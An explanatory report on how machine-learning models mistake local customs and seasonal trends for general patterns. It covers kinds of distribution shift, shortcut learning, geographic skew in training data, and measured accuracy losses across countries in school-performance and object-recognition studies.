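# When learned models mistake local customs and passing market trends for general patterns

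## What does it mean to mistake a local pattern for a general one?

Machine-learning models make predictions from regularities in past records, such as which patients came back to hospital, which borrowers repaid, or which words tend to follow which. Those records always come from particular places and times, perhaps a handful of hospitals, a few years of trading, or websites from some countries much more than others. Many of the regularities hold far beyond their origin, but others depend on a custom, policy or fashion that was in force where and when the data was collected. A model that has learned one of these will keep applying it after its owners move it to another country, or simply keep it running for another year, often with no outward sign of trouble. In this report, the "context" of a set of data is the place, period, market or institution it came from (many papers use "environment"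 or "domain" instead).

Suppose a shop sells red and plain gift boxes. In the weeks before Lunar New Year, 60% of the red boxes and 30% of the plain ones sell within a week. In June, 30% of both sell within a week, as they do all year in a town that does not keep the festival. The owner trains a model on the records from before the festival, and it learns that red boxes sell at twice the rate of plain ones, which is true of those records. If the owner then uses the model to order stock for June, it will predict twice as many sales of red boxes as the shop actually gets.

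X stands for the inputs, the facts a model receives about each case, and Y for the outcome it has to predict. Here X is the colour of a box and Y is whether it sells within a week. The model estimates the conditional probability P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", which in this example is the share of boxes of a given colour that sell within a week. Before the festival P(sold|red) = 0.6 and P(sold|plain) = 0.3, and in June both are 0.3. The training data come from a context that researchers call the source, and people use the model in a context they call the target.

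Colour affects the chance of a sale but does not determine it, and a probability allows for factors missing from the ledger. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), a theoretical paper on how large a model's error can grow after a change of context, uses probabilities for this reason, whereas much earlier theory assumed a fixed rule that assigns one outcome to each input. In the shop, the missing factor is how soon the festival will take place. This is a hidden context variable, which differs between contexts and affects the outcome but does not appear in the data. If the ledger also recorded the date and town, "red sells" could become "red sells before Lunar New Year where people celebrate it", which is true all year round.

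### Kinds of shift

The joint probability P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each combination, such as "red and sold". It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, derives the usual kinds of shift from these factors, according to which one changes and which stays the same.

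In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the supplier starts sending the shop four red boxes for every plain one instead of equal numbers. The share of stock sold before the festival rises from 45% to 54%, but each red box still has a 60% chance of selling by then and each plain box a 30% chance, so the model's predictions remain correct.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, P(Y), changes while the make-up of each outcome group, P(X|Y), stays the same. Label shift suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so in an epidemic more people have the disease but each patient's symptoms are much the same as before. In a shop, a box's colour comes before its sale, so a natural case is hard to find, but careless bookkeeping can produce one. This happens if a clerk fills the training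 file with equal numbers of sold and unsold boxes when only 45 in every 100 actually sold. In that file, 65% of red boxes and 34% of plain ones sell. Both rates are higher than the real ones, so P(Y|X) has changed too, even though customers behave as they did before.

This kind of movement is easy to undo once the true frequencies are known. The correction in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) multiplies each outcome's probability by the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here the ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for sold boxes and 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 for unsold ones. After rescaling, the estimate for red returns to 60%.

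Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A red box that had a 60% chance of selling in January has a 30% chance in June. Reweighting sold and unsold boxes cannot account for this, because it multiplies the odds of a sale by the same factor for every colour, whereas between January and June the odds for red boxes fall from 3:2 to 3:7 and the odds for plain boxes stay the same. When the change happens over time, it is usually called concept drift. Mistaking a local pattern for a general one mainly involves concept shift.

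It is also widely considered the hardest kind, because P(Y|X) is what a predictive model estimates. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, nobody could detect the change. The same is true in the shop, where a June shelf that is half red and half plain looks just like a January shelf, and only the sales differ. The chapter's everyday cases are closer to the gift boxes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, and a recommendation system that worked all winter keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas.

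Strict definitions of concept shift also require P(X) to stay the same. In real shops and countries it seldom does; the owner will probably stock fewer red boxes in June anyway. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set aside the case where P(X) and P(Y|X) both change because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve. It is hard to believe that this case is rare in a move between countries, where both the people and their habits differ. It makes more sense to use the term concept shift whenever P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) changes too. More recent theory also allows for mixtures. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), for instance, analyses shifts that combine covariate and label shift, after critics had found either assumption too narrow by itself.

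Papers on distribution shift define their terms differently, so readers should check each paper's definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed six names for distribution shift in general, and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which most others held fixed. More recently, *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) unchanged, whereas the standard definition holds P(X|Y) fixed.

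### Coincidence, local pattern, unfamiliar input

A model can fail in a new place for reasons unrelated to local customs, and people often confuse these reasons with one another.

One possibility is coincidence. Suppose ten boxes in the January ledger had scratched price stickers and eight of them sold. Customers don't care about scratches, so the expected rate is 45%, and eight or more of the ten would sell by luck a little under 3% of the time. But in a ledger with a hundred irrelevant marks, each on ten boxes, two or three on average will look this good. A model that relies on them has overfitted, meaning that it does well on its training records and badly on new records of the same kind. In another week of sales from the same shop, still before the festival, boxes with scratched stickers would sell at about 45%, while red boxes would still sell at about 60%.

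So the usual check, a test on held-back records from the same source, catches coincidences and lets local patterns through. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case of this. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. It sorted new pictures of the same sort very well. When the researchers moved the shapes, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape. They call such rules shortcuts: rules that pass a test on similar data and fail on data that differ systematically. On pictures laid out like the training set, a rule based on position and a rule based on shape give the same answers, so no score on those pictures can separate them. (Why training settles on one rule over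 the other is a separate question, about what it rewards.)

In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024), Lasko, Strobl and Stead distinguish patterns that are in the training data "only by chance" from patterns that are real but differ between sites (a site is a location in both space and time). A powerful enough model can learn to use the fact that a chest X-ray came from a particular machine, or that a laboratory ran a test at a weekend. These facts reflect how one hospital works, and they do help to predict what happens to its patients. Lasko and colleagues believe that a noticeable share of reported failures at new hospitals is unrecognised overfitting, though they suspect that real differences between sites drive many of them. They know of no experiment that has measured the proportions.

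A model can also learn a general pattern and then make errors on inputs outside the range of its data. Suppose discounts work the same way in every town and every month, but the shop has tried only small ones. It sells 30% of plain boxes at full price, 45% at a tenth off and 60% at a fifth off. A model that fits a straight line to these figures will predict that 105% of the boxes sell at half price. P(Y|X) is the same everywhere, but the model has no data on deep discounts, which a half-price weekend at any branch would supply. For the red boxes, by contrast, January records from a hundred more festival towns would only make the 60% figure more precise, and the owner needs records from June.

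### "Spurious correlation"

Many researchers would call both the scratched stickers and the red boxes "spurious correlations". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, so that changing one quantity would not change the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, name two sources of such correlations, chance and a third variable that drives both quantities. For example, tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable enough to predict one from the other.

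By that definition, the gift box pattern may not be spurious. If shoppers before Lunar New Year want red for its own sake, then colour does cause sales, and the owner could sell more plain boxes by wrapping them in red paper. The pattern still fails in June. The correlation between tides and moonlight is spurious by the same definition, yet it holds across many places and years. Knowing whether a pattern is causal is therefore not enough to tell whether it will hold in other places and times, even if causal patterns do so more often.

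Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang searched for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and sorted 287 of them by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. Another 104 papers objected that it was irrelevant to the task, 80 that it was harmful, and 53 that a human would not use it, with some papers giving more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. The percentages are rough because the sample came from a keyword search and a small team judged how to sort the papers, but the gap between 126 and 12 is too wide for that to matter much.

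The complaint about generalisation is ambiguous. Among the definitions that Bell and Wang collected, one paper defines spurious correlations as holding in training data but not in test data, which describes the scratched stickers. Another calls them "environment-specific", which describes the red boxes. A reader who sees "spurious correlation" cannot tell which is meant, although more data from the same shop would fix the problem with the stickers and not the one with the red boxes. The remaining objections hardly apply to the red boxes, where the only problem is that somebody used the pattern in June. Colour is relevant to whether a gift sells, any shopkeeper would take it into account, and it harms nobody.

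### General for which contexts?

Bell and Wang found that researchers who ask for correlations that generalise seldom specify where those correlations should hold. One can always construct a distribution in which a given pattern fails, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. The requirement has to cover a narrower range of contexts, and the choice of range affects whether a pattern counts as general. For example, a pattern in photographs may hold in another city but fail on another continent. A general pattern, then, is one that holds in every context where people intend to use the model, while a local pattern is a real one that holds in some contexts and fails in others.

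Learning a local pattern is not a fault in a model that is used only where it was built. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue this in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, using two hypothetical hospitals. Hospital A builds a model to flag patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and a study there finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and gets poor results because, unlike hospital A, it has no antibiotic stewardship programme, a policy on how doctors prescribe antibiotics. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to give up a model that works on its own patients.

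*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict which children in hospital will need intensive care. The models were developed on data from many institutions and performed excellently on independent data from many institutions, but they did much worse at a single hospital. When the researchers applied the same method to that hospital's own records, the resulting models performed very well. They think this is probably because the predicted outcome, where a child will be treated next, depends on local matters such as free beds, nursing capacity and care protocols. Training on data from many places did not make the original models safe for any given place, because what they had learned about the average hospital was wrong for this one. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports a related result from intensive care,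 where simpler models built only on local data often beat complex ones from outside.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, calls the demand that every medical model work at every site "a bit misplaced" in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He makes an exception for models based on biology alone, which should work the same way for everyone. Futoma and colleagues make a similar exception for research into the causes of disease, where one hospital's practices would get in the way. For a model that has to serve many hospitals, developers can either drop local patterns or train the model to recognize where each one applies.

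Using a model only at the hospital where it was trained does not remove the problem altogether, because the hospital can change. Futoma and colleagues hold that any system in clinical use must at least keep working on future patients at its own hospital. If hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, its model could go wrong, and the staff would have to know to update it.

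## Why does ordinary training not separate local patterns from general ones?

In the gift shop's ledger from the weeks before Lunar New Year, 60% of red boxes sold. This fits an all-year rule, where a red box has a 60% chance of selling in any week, and a festival rule, where the chance is 60% before the festival and 30% in all other weeks. The two rules give identical probabilities for every box in the ledger, so an owner who initially found them equally plausible has no reason to favor either one after reading it.

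Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not settle the question. A better algorithm doesn't help, because no method that learns from the ledger alone can decide between explanations that fit it equally well.

A few records from a well-chosen context can do more to distinguish a local rule from a general one than years of records from the usual context. If the owner puts out ten red boxes in June and three sell, that result is about six times as probable under the festival rule as under the all-year rule. If six out of twenty sell, the result is almost forty times as probable under the festival rule. But January and June differ in more than the festival. "Red sells before the festival" and "red sells in winter" predict the same sales in both months, so to choose between them the owner would need January sales from a town that does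 not celebrate the festival.

### Pooling records from several contexts

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the records and adjusts the model to minimise the average error, without regard to where each record came from.

Suppose the owner pools a whole year of sales, but the ledger still has no dates. Let c stand for the context, here either the festival weeks or the rest of the year. For a given colour, the chance of a sale in the pool is an average over contexts:

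P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) P(c|X)

P(Y|X,c) is the chance that a box of that colour sells in context c, and P(c|X) is the share of that colour's records that come from c. If 90% of the red-box records come from festival weeks, the model learns

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57

Before the festival this is only 0.03 too low. In June it is 0.27 too high.

The weights depend on the red boxes alone, so a ledger can look balanced and still produce this result. Imagine 500 records from festival weeks and 500 from the rest of the year, with 450 red boxes among the former and 50 among the latter. Half of all the records come from each context, but the red ones still split 90 to 10. (The festival affects both what the owner stocks and what customers buy, which makes it a hidden confounder in statistical terms.)

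The average error barely reveals the problem. A prediction's squared error is the square of its distance from the outcome, where a sale counts as 1 and no sale as 0. On the red boxes, a model that always predicts 0.57 has an average squared error of 0.245. A model that had the dates, and predicted 0.6 or 0.3 accordingly, would have 0.237. The difference is only about 3% because most of the error comes from chance in which boxes sell.

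More records in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 0.57, and equal numbers of red boxes from both contexts would move it to 0.45, which is wrong for both. Adding a date column lets the model learn 0.6 and 0.3 separately, provided it is flexible enough to use the column. A model that adds a fixed bonus for red to a fixed bonus for festival weeks cannot represent a preference for red that exists only in those weeks. Given equal numbers of all four kinds of record, its best predictions are 0.525 for red boxes before the festival and 0.375 for red boxes in June.

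The data doesn't have to record the context explicitly if the inputs contain clues to it, such as a currency, a language or a greeting on the receipt. A clue changes P(c|X). If customers mention the festival only in festival weeks, a red box with a message mentioning the festival must come from one of those weeks, so the right prediction is 0.6.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, use the same formula for language models, with the user's cultural background in place of c. They tested it with questions about pictures, such as what temperature to set an oven to. A French user needs the answer in Celsius and an American user needs it in Fahrenheit. The preceding conversation held clues to one of ten countries, such as the name of a French shop. The best models of each family identified the background about 80% of the time after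 one clue and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, but most of this gap closed when the prompt instructed the models to work out the background before answering. The models evidently had information about both the user's country and its units, but often failed to combine the two. All the models were fairly small or built for speed, and the gap narrowed with size, so it may be smaller in the largest systems.

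The same experiment suggests that the formula only roughly predicts a language model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no country or year. Given no clues, the models that guessed a country mostly guessed the United States, yet they answered in metric units. About 70% of the speed units in the web text that Miao and colleagues searched were imperial, so a default answer does not simply follow the most frequent usage in raw text.

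### When the general feature would have been enough

In the shop, a model has an obvious reason to use colour, because nothing else in the ledger helps to predict a sale. It is less obvious why training would pick up a local feature when a general one gives the right answer every time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this question in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. The standard example is sorting photographs of cows and camels, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. An animal's shape identifies it perfectly, while the background is right only most of the time. Earlier explanations assumed that the shape was not fully informative, or that the background was easier to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks where neither condition held and still found two reasons for a model to rely on the background, which they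 call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew arises because large groups contain more odd cases than small ones. Take a simple classifier that multiplies a shape value by one weight and a background value by another, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Grass counts as +1 and sand as −1. The max-margin classifier, a common standard, uses the smallest weights that give every cow in the training photographs a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. Suppose that one of the many cows on grass is blurred and has a shape value of only 0.1, while the few cows on sand are all clear, with a value of 1. Likewise, one of the many camels on sand is blurred, with a value of −0.1, while the few camels on grass are all clear, with a value of −1.

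With shape alone, the classifier needs a weight of 10 to give the blurred cow a score of 1. But a weight of 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on background also works. The blurred cow on grass scores 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores 1.82 − 0.82 = 1. These weights are much smaller, so the max-margin standard selects them. If someone later photographs a blurred cow on sand, it scores 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 and the classifier calls it a camel, although its shape alone would have given the right answer.

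Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights that a shape-only classifier needs to fit the photographs with unusual backgrounds, divided by the size it needs to fit all the photographs. The trained classifier's weight on the background then lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r = 0.04, this weight is at least 0.6, and switching the background lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong one of −0.2. If r = 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier ignores the background. In practice, r tends to be small when unusual backgrounds are rare, because the weights needed to fit real images grow with the number of images. The researchers observed this growth in handwritten digits and small photographs, and they suspect that it occurs because larger sets contain more hard cases.

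Statistical skew comes from how often each kind of photograph appears and how long training lasts. Duplicating a photograph doesn't change a max-margin classifier, but it does affect gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, with every photograph contributing to each step. Suppose all the animals are equally clear, with shape values of +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and 90% of them appear against their usual background. The max-margin classifier ignores the background. At the start of gradient descent, however, all the errors are about the same size, so 90% of the photographs push the background weight up and 10% push it down. The net push is 0.8, compared with 1 for shape.

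As the classifier improves, its errors shrink, so each training step changes the weights less. Under the error measure that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the background weight in this example levels off at about 1.1, while the shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The background weight is still about a sixth of the shape weight after a thousand units of time, and about a twelfth after a million. If training stops after a thousand units, the classifier still recognises a clear cow on sand, but not one whose shape value is below about a sixth.

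To check that this happens in neural networks, the researchers had to separate the two skews. They made two copies of each image in a set and added an artificial feature that matched the image's class in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Then they repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The repetition added no new images, so it could not create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the added feature than networks trained on the balanced set from before the repetition, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

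The two skews need different repairs. Repeating the cows on sand until both backgrounds are equally common should remove the statistical skew. But the copies add no new blurred cows, so the geometric skew remains until someone photographs more cows on sand. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the network experiments used small, artificial tasks. The results are good evidence that both mechanisms exist, but they don't show how much the mechanisms contribute to failures in hospitals or markets.

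### Text seldom names its context

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote for other purposes. A recipe from Ohio gives an oven temperature of 350 degrees without specifying "Fahrenheit", and a local newspaper reports that schools reopen in September without adding "in this country", because their readers already know these things. When developers pool such text with text from elsewhere, the pooled text still contains the customs but often lacks the information about where they apply.

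People tend to leave out the obvious when they write, which researchers call reporting bias. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", so a model that treats frequency in text as frequency in the world will rank murder as more common than breathing. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined this bias in image captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. People rarely mention in a caption how many spectators are in a picture or what is absent from it. The researchers estimated that in one collection of two billion captioned images, only 0.1% of captions actually described where one thing was in relation to another.

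Larger collections and larger models did little for most of the missing skills. Across 32 versions of an image-and-text model, more computation improved counting but helped only slightly with negation and not at all with spatial relations or "before" and "after". Adding captions translated from other languages worsened results on three of the four skills. Asking caption writers to include negations worked better, raising the number of captions that contained one from 2 in 100 to 52 in 100. The paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence, since several commercial models of the time scored above 90% on spatial relations. Their makers had not published the training data, so scale, better data or both could be responsible.

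Kamath and colleagues looked for facts that everyone omits. But a custom too ordinary for locals to mention may be worth a paragraph to a visitor from another country. Text from more countries can therefore fill some gaps about customs, though not gaps about counting spectators. How much it helps depends largely on which countries the text comes from and whether a model can identify them.

### Where training text comes from

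Common Crawl, whose web archive is a main source of training text, counts its pages by the ending of their web addresses. In 2026, 45% of the pages end in .com or .net, which do not indicate a country. European country endings account for 30% of pages, Asian ones for 9%, South American ones for 3% and African ones for 0.6%. North American endings account for only 1.6%, but this understates the region's share because so many American sites use .com.

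*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses alone to try to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, two large public collections for training language models. It could assign one to only 26% of them. Where a page declared its own region, even the most confident labels matched it in only 41% of cases. Some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, as with an Egyptian recipe on a French server. Some of the other 74% of documents might still be assigned a region using clues in their text.

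The language of a text is a poor guide to the country it comes from. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42% of a late-2025 crawl, followed by Russian at 6.5%. The 42% figure does not show how much of the English came from Nigeria and how much from the United States. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the countries represented in language datasets, found that 89% of Chinese-language records relate to China. It also found that other widely used languages vary, with some dominated by one or a few countries and others spread over many.

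Spelling gives some idea of the balance between American and British conventions in English training text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six large training collections. For words with two spellings, the American one's average share ranged from 73% to 87% across the collections. The paper also covers 21 datasets for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model with sample conversations and human ratings. American forms predominated in all 21 and made up 76% of the matches overall, so the later stage did not correct the earlier imbalance. Spelling can give a model only a rather weak clue to context, because British conventions are also established in India, Nigeria and Australia.

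Captions are similarly skewed. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) analysed four large image collections and found that the United States was the most frequently represented country, with 14% to 21% of the captions that could be linked to a country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions overrepresented the United States, Britain and Canada and underrepresented African and South American countries, whereas Japanese captions were most often about Japan. If people rarely name their own country in captions, these counts probably miss many pictures taken there.

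### What more varied data can repair

Adding languages to the training data brings in more societies only if the text describes how people there live. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Such text may teach a model a language's grammar, but it contains little about what speakers pay for lunch or how they address a landlord.

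Keeping a record of each document's origin helps with customs that are already in the data. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained language models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. Some models received each article with its web address, country and continent at the start, and others received the same articles without this information. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question for two countries and checked whether the model preferred the right answer for both.

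Models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) succeeded on 6.0% of the questions when trained without labels and 7.8% when trained with them. Models with three billion parameters succeeded on 21.4% and 24.1%. Labels helped a little at both sizes, but increasing the model's size helped much more, which fits the idea that a capable enough model can infer a good deal of context from clues. These models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether labels would still matter in a leading system.

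Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent at a time out of the training data. The models became worse at predicting news from the missing continent, whether or not they had been trained with labels. Labels can only help a model sort customs that appear in its training data. The remedy for a missing country is to collect text there, but data on next year's fashions cannot be collected yet.

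## How much accuracy do predictive models lose in another country?

The loss in another country ranges from nothing to everything a model had learned. A model trained on American data to identify top science students works slightly better in Sweden than in the United States, but no better than guessing in Indonesia. An average over countries doesn't show this range or which kind of shift caused a loss. Few experiments measure the kinds of shift separately, but an experiment's design can often rule one out.

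### School results in 65 countries

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, used 2015 data from PISA, an international survey in which students take a standard test and answer questions about their homes, schools and attitudes. Their model used about 200 of these facts to predict which students were in the top tenth of their country in science. The researchers trained it on 4,572 American students and applied it, unchanged, to about 460,000 students in 65 countries.

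Only one student in ten belongs to the top group, so a model that always answers "no" is right in 90% of cases. Li and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of top students that the model finds and the share of other students that it correctly leaves out. Always answering "no" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The model scored 71.6% on American students whose records it had not seen, and 60.2% on average across the countries. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost slightly more than half of its advantage over guessing. It scored 74% in Sweden and 50% in Indonesia. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

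Li and colleagues repeated the training procedure on each country's own students to check whether school results are harder to predict in poorer countries, for instance because power cuts interrupt studying. The national models were more accurate than the American one, and their accuracy was unrelated to the development index (a correlation of −0.01). The questionnaires therefore contained enough information to predict results in poorer countries too. But training a separate model for each country requires a lot of data. PISA tested about 7,000 students per country on average, and surveys this detailed are rare in the less developed countries, where the American model does worst.

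Label shift cannot explain the loss, because the top group is a tenth of the students in every country. But in a country with low test scores, that tenth may include students whose scores would be ordinary in the United States. The American model might then place nearly everyone outside the top group and score close to 50%, even if books and lessons affect test scores the same way in both countries.

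This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found the same decline in the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of the top group higher than a randomly chosen student outside it. AUC depends only on how the model ranks students within a country, so a model that was merely too strict would still do well on it.

The importance of the predictors also differed between countries. Li and colleagues fitted a separate linear model for each of the 53 countries that had recorded the same variables, then compared the weights on each predictor. Personal ambition and enjoyment of science strongly predicted high scores in the United States but mattered less in less developed countries. Whether a student eats dinner and whether the student can use a computer for scientific simulations mattered more in those countries. The weight on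 watching television after school had no systematic relation to development. The weights on students' feelings and attitudes varied most with national development, with an average absolute correlation of 0.26, against about 0.16 for family circumstances, school conditions and plain facts such as grade and gender.

These comparisons are good evidence that the relationship differs between countries, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy this difference causes. The researchers measured each weight relative to the spread of answers within a country, so a weight can be smaller in one country simply because its students differ less from one another. They also filled gaps in the foreign questionnaires with typical American answers, as a user without local data would have to, which put the American model at a disadvantage wherever typical answers are different. Working out how much each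 cause contributes requires additional methods, such as those the WhyShift benchmark applies to moves between American states and cities.

### Soap, stoves and toothbrushes

In object recognition, the model predicts the name of an object from a picture, and the object causes the picture. A natural question is whether soap looks different in another country or, in the notation used earlier, whether P(X|Y) has changed.

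In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each household's monthly income. They covered 117 kinds of household item, and an answer counted as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the item. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States, and about 10 points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. All six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food.

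DeVries and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to differences in how items look and where people keep them. Their two main examples are dish soap and toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. A model that has learned the shape of a toothbrush can recognise one anywhere, even on a kitchen wall, but a model that relies on tiles and a sink has learned a local pattern. Soap can be harder to recognise. A pale block on a dish might usually be cheese in one country and soap in another, which would be concept shift.

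Sometimes the meaning of the label changes as well. Dollar Street names some items by their use, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show the pots a family uses to keep food cool. Being good at recognising steel refrigerators doesn't help a model with that picture. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tests how much such names matter with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. When the captions only named the item, CLIP's scores for Dollar Street pictures rose with household income. When the captions also gave the item's function, the scores hardly changed with income. Some of the disadvantage of poorer homes therefore comes from the words researchers use to test the model. However, a higher score for a caption doesn't necessarily mean that the model identifies the item correctly.

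Poor photographs could also lower accuracy, as could objects that are partly hidden or hard to see against a busy background. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reduced these problems by paying more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. The number of pictures was roughly equal across regions and kinds of object, so the mix of objects could not cause much of a difference in accuracy between regions.

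CLIP correctly identified 85.8% of the European pictures and 78.7% of the African ones, with the other regions in between. To see how much accuracy would vary by chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the pictures of each object into six random groups, 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the random results. With so many objects and regions, a few would do so by chance, but 21 still did under a stricter threshold that allows for testing 40 objects.

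Accuracy differs much more between regions for some objects than the regional averages show. CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but only about 60% of those in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. Stoves with one or two burners came mostly from Africa and Southeast Asia. Because lighting, framing and the mix of objects were largely controlled, the objects' appearance is the most likely cause of these gaps. The gaps are probably larger than those for ordinary objects, because Ramaswamy and colleagues selected objects likely to look different around the world.

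### Adapting with unlabelled pictures

Labels cost money, but unlabelled pictures from a new country are usually easy to get. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to adjust a model to a target using unlabelled pictures from that target. Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, tested four such methods on two datasets. In Dollar Street, the source was Europe and North America, and the target was Africa, Asia and South America. In GeoYFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, the source was North America, and the target was Asia, Australia and South America. The researchers measured accuracy on pictures from the target, averaged over the kinds of object.

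| Model | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source | 54.7% | 42.9% |
| Best adaptation method | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Trained on labelled target pictures | 67.7% | 56.8% |

The best method, self-training, recovered 4 of the 13 points between the two extremes on Dollar Street, and little more than 2 of the 14 points on GeoYFCC. The model labels the target pictures, then trains on the labels it assigns with at least 90% confidence. This can help with pictures that are only slightly unusual. But if the model labels Nepalese soap as food with high confidence, training on that label will strengthen the mistake.

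The gaps in the table slightly overstate the effect of geography, because the models trained on the target had two to three times as many pictures as those trained on the source. More pictures usually improve accuracy wherever they come from.

The experiment offers some evidence about the cause. Prabhu and colleagues trained on every category equally often and gave each equal weight in the average, so differences in how common each category is explain little of the loss. They describe two other changes. An object's surroundings may differ, as with the toothbrushes, which appeared mostly in bathrooms in the source pictures. The varieties within a category may also occur in different proportions. For example, "cleaning equipment" includes vacuum cleaners and brooms, and brooms make up a larger share in the target. Among the 40 categories whose varieties changed most, the larger the change,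 the further the model tended to fall behind one trained on the target. The correlations were 0.44 on Dollar Street and 0.39 on GeoYFCC, so the change in varieties accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in this gap between categories. The researchers did not study changes in what a category means, such as when people call the same seat a chair in one country and a sofa in another.

Labelled pictures help more. Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE pictures to training data from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs from the web. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on Dollar Street and by 20.9 points on GeoDE pictures held back for testing.

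### Do better models have smaller gaps?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, compared 98 image models, from old, weak ones to the strongest of the time. For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, a model gained about half a point on Dollar Street, which contains photos from ordinary homes around the world. It gained 1.4 points on the usual tests of robustness, which use sketches, artistic renderings and objects in odd poses. A developer who checked only those tests would have overestimated how much a better model improves results in those homes.

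The accuracy gap between European and African pictures on Dollar Street grew from 5.4 points in the weakest models to 19.1 in the strongest. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. Part of this growth in the gap is unavoidable, because a model that recognises only 10% of European objects cannot be more than 10 points worse in Africa.

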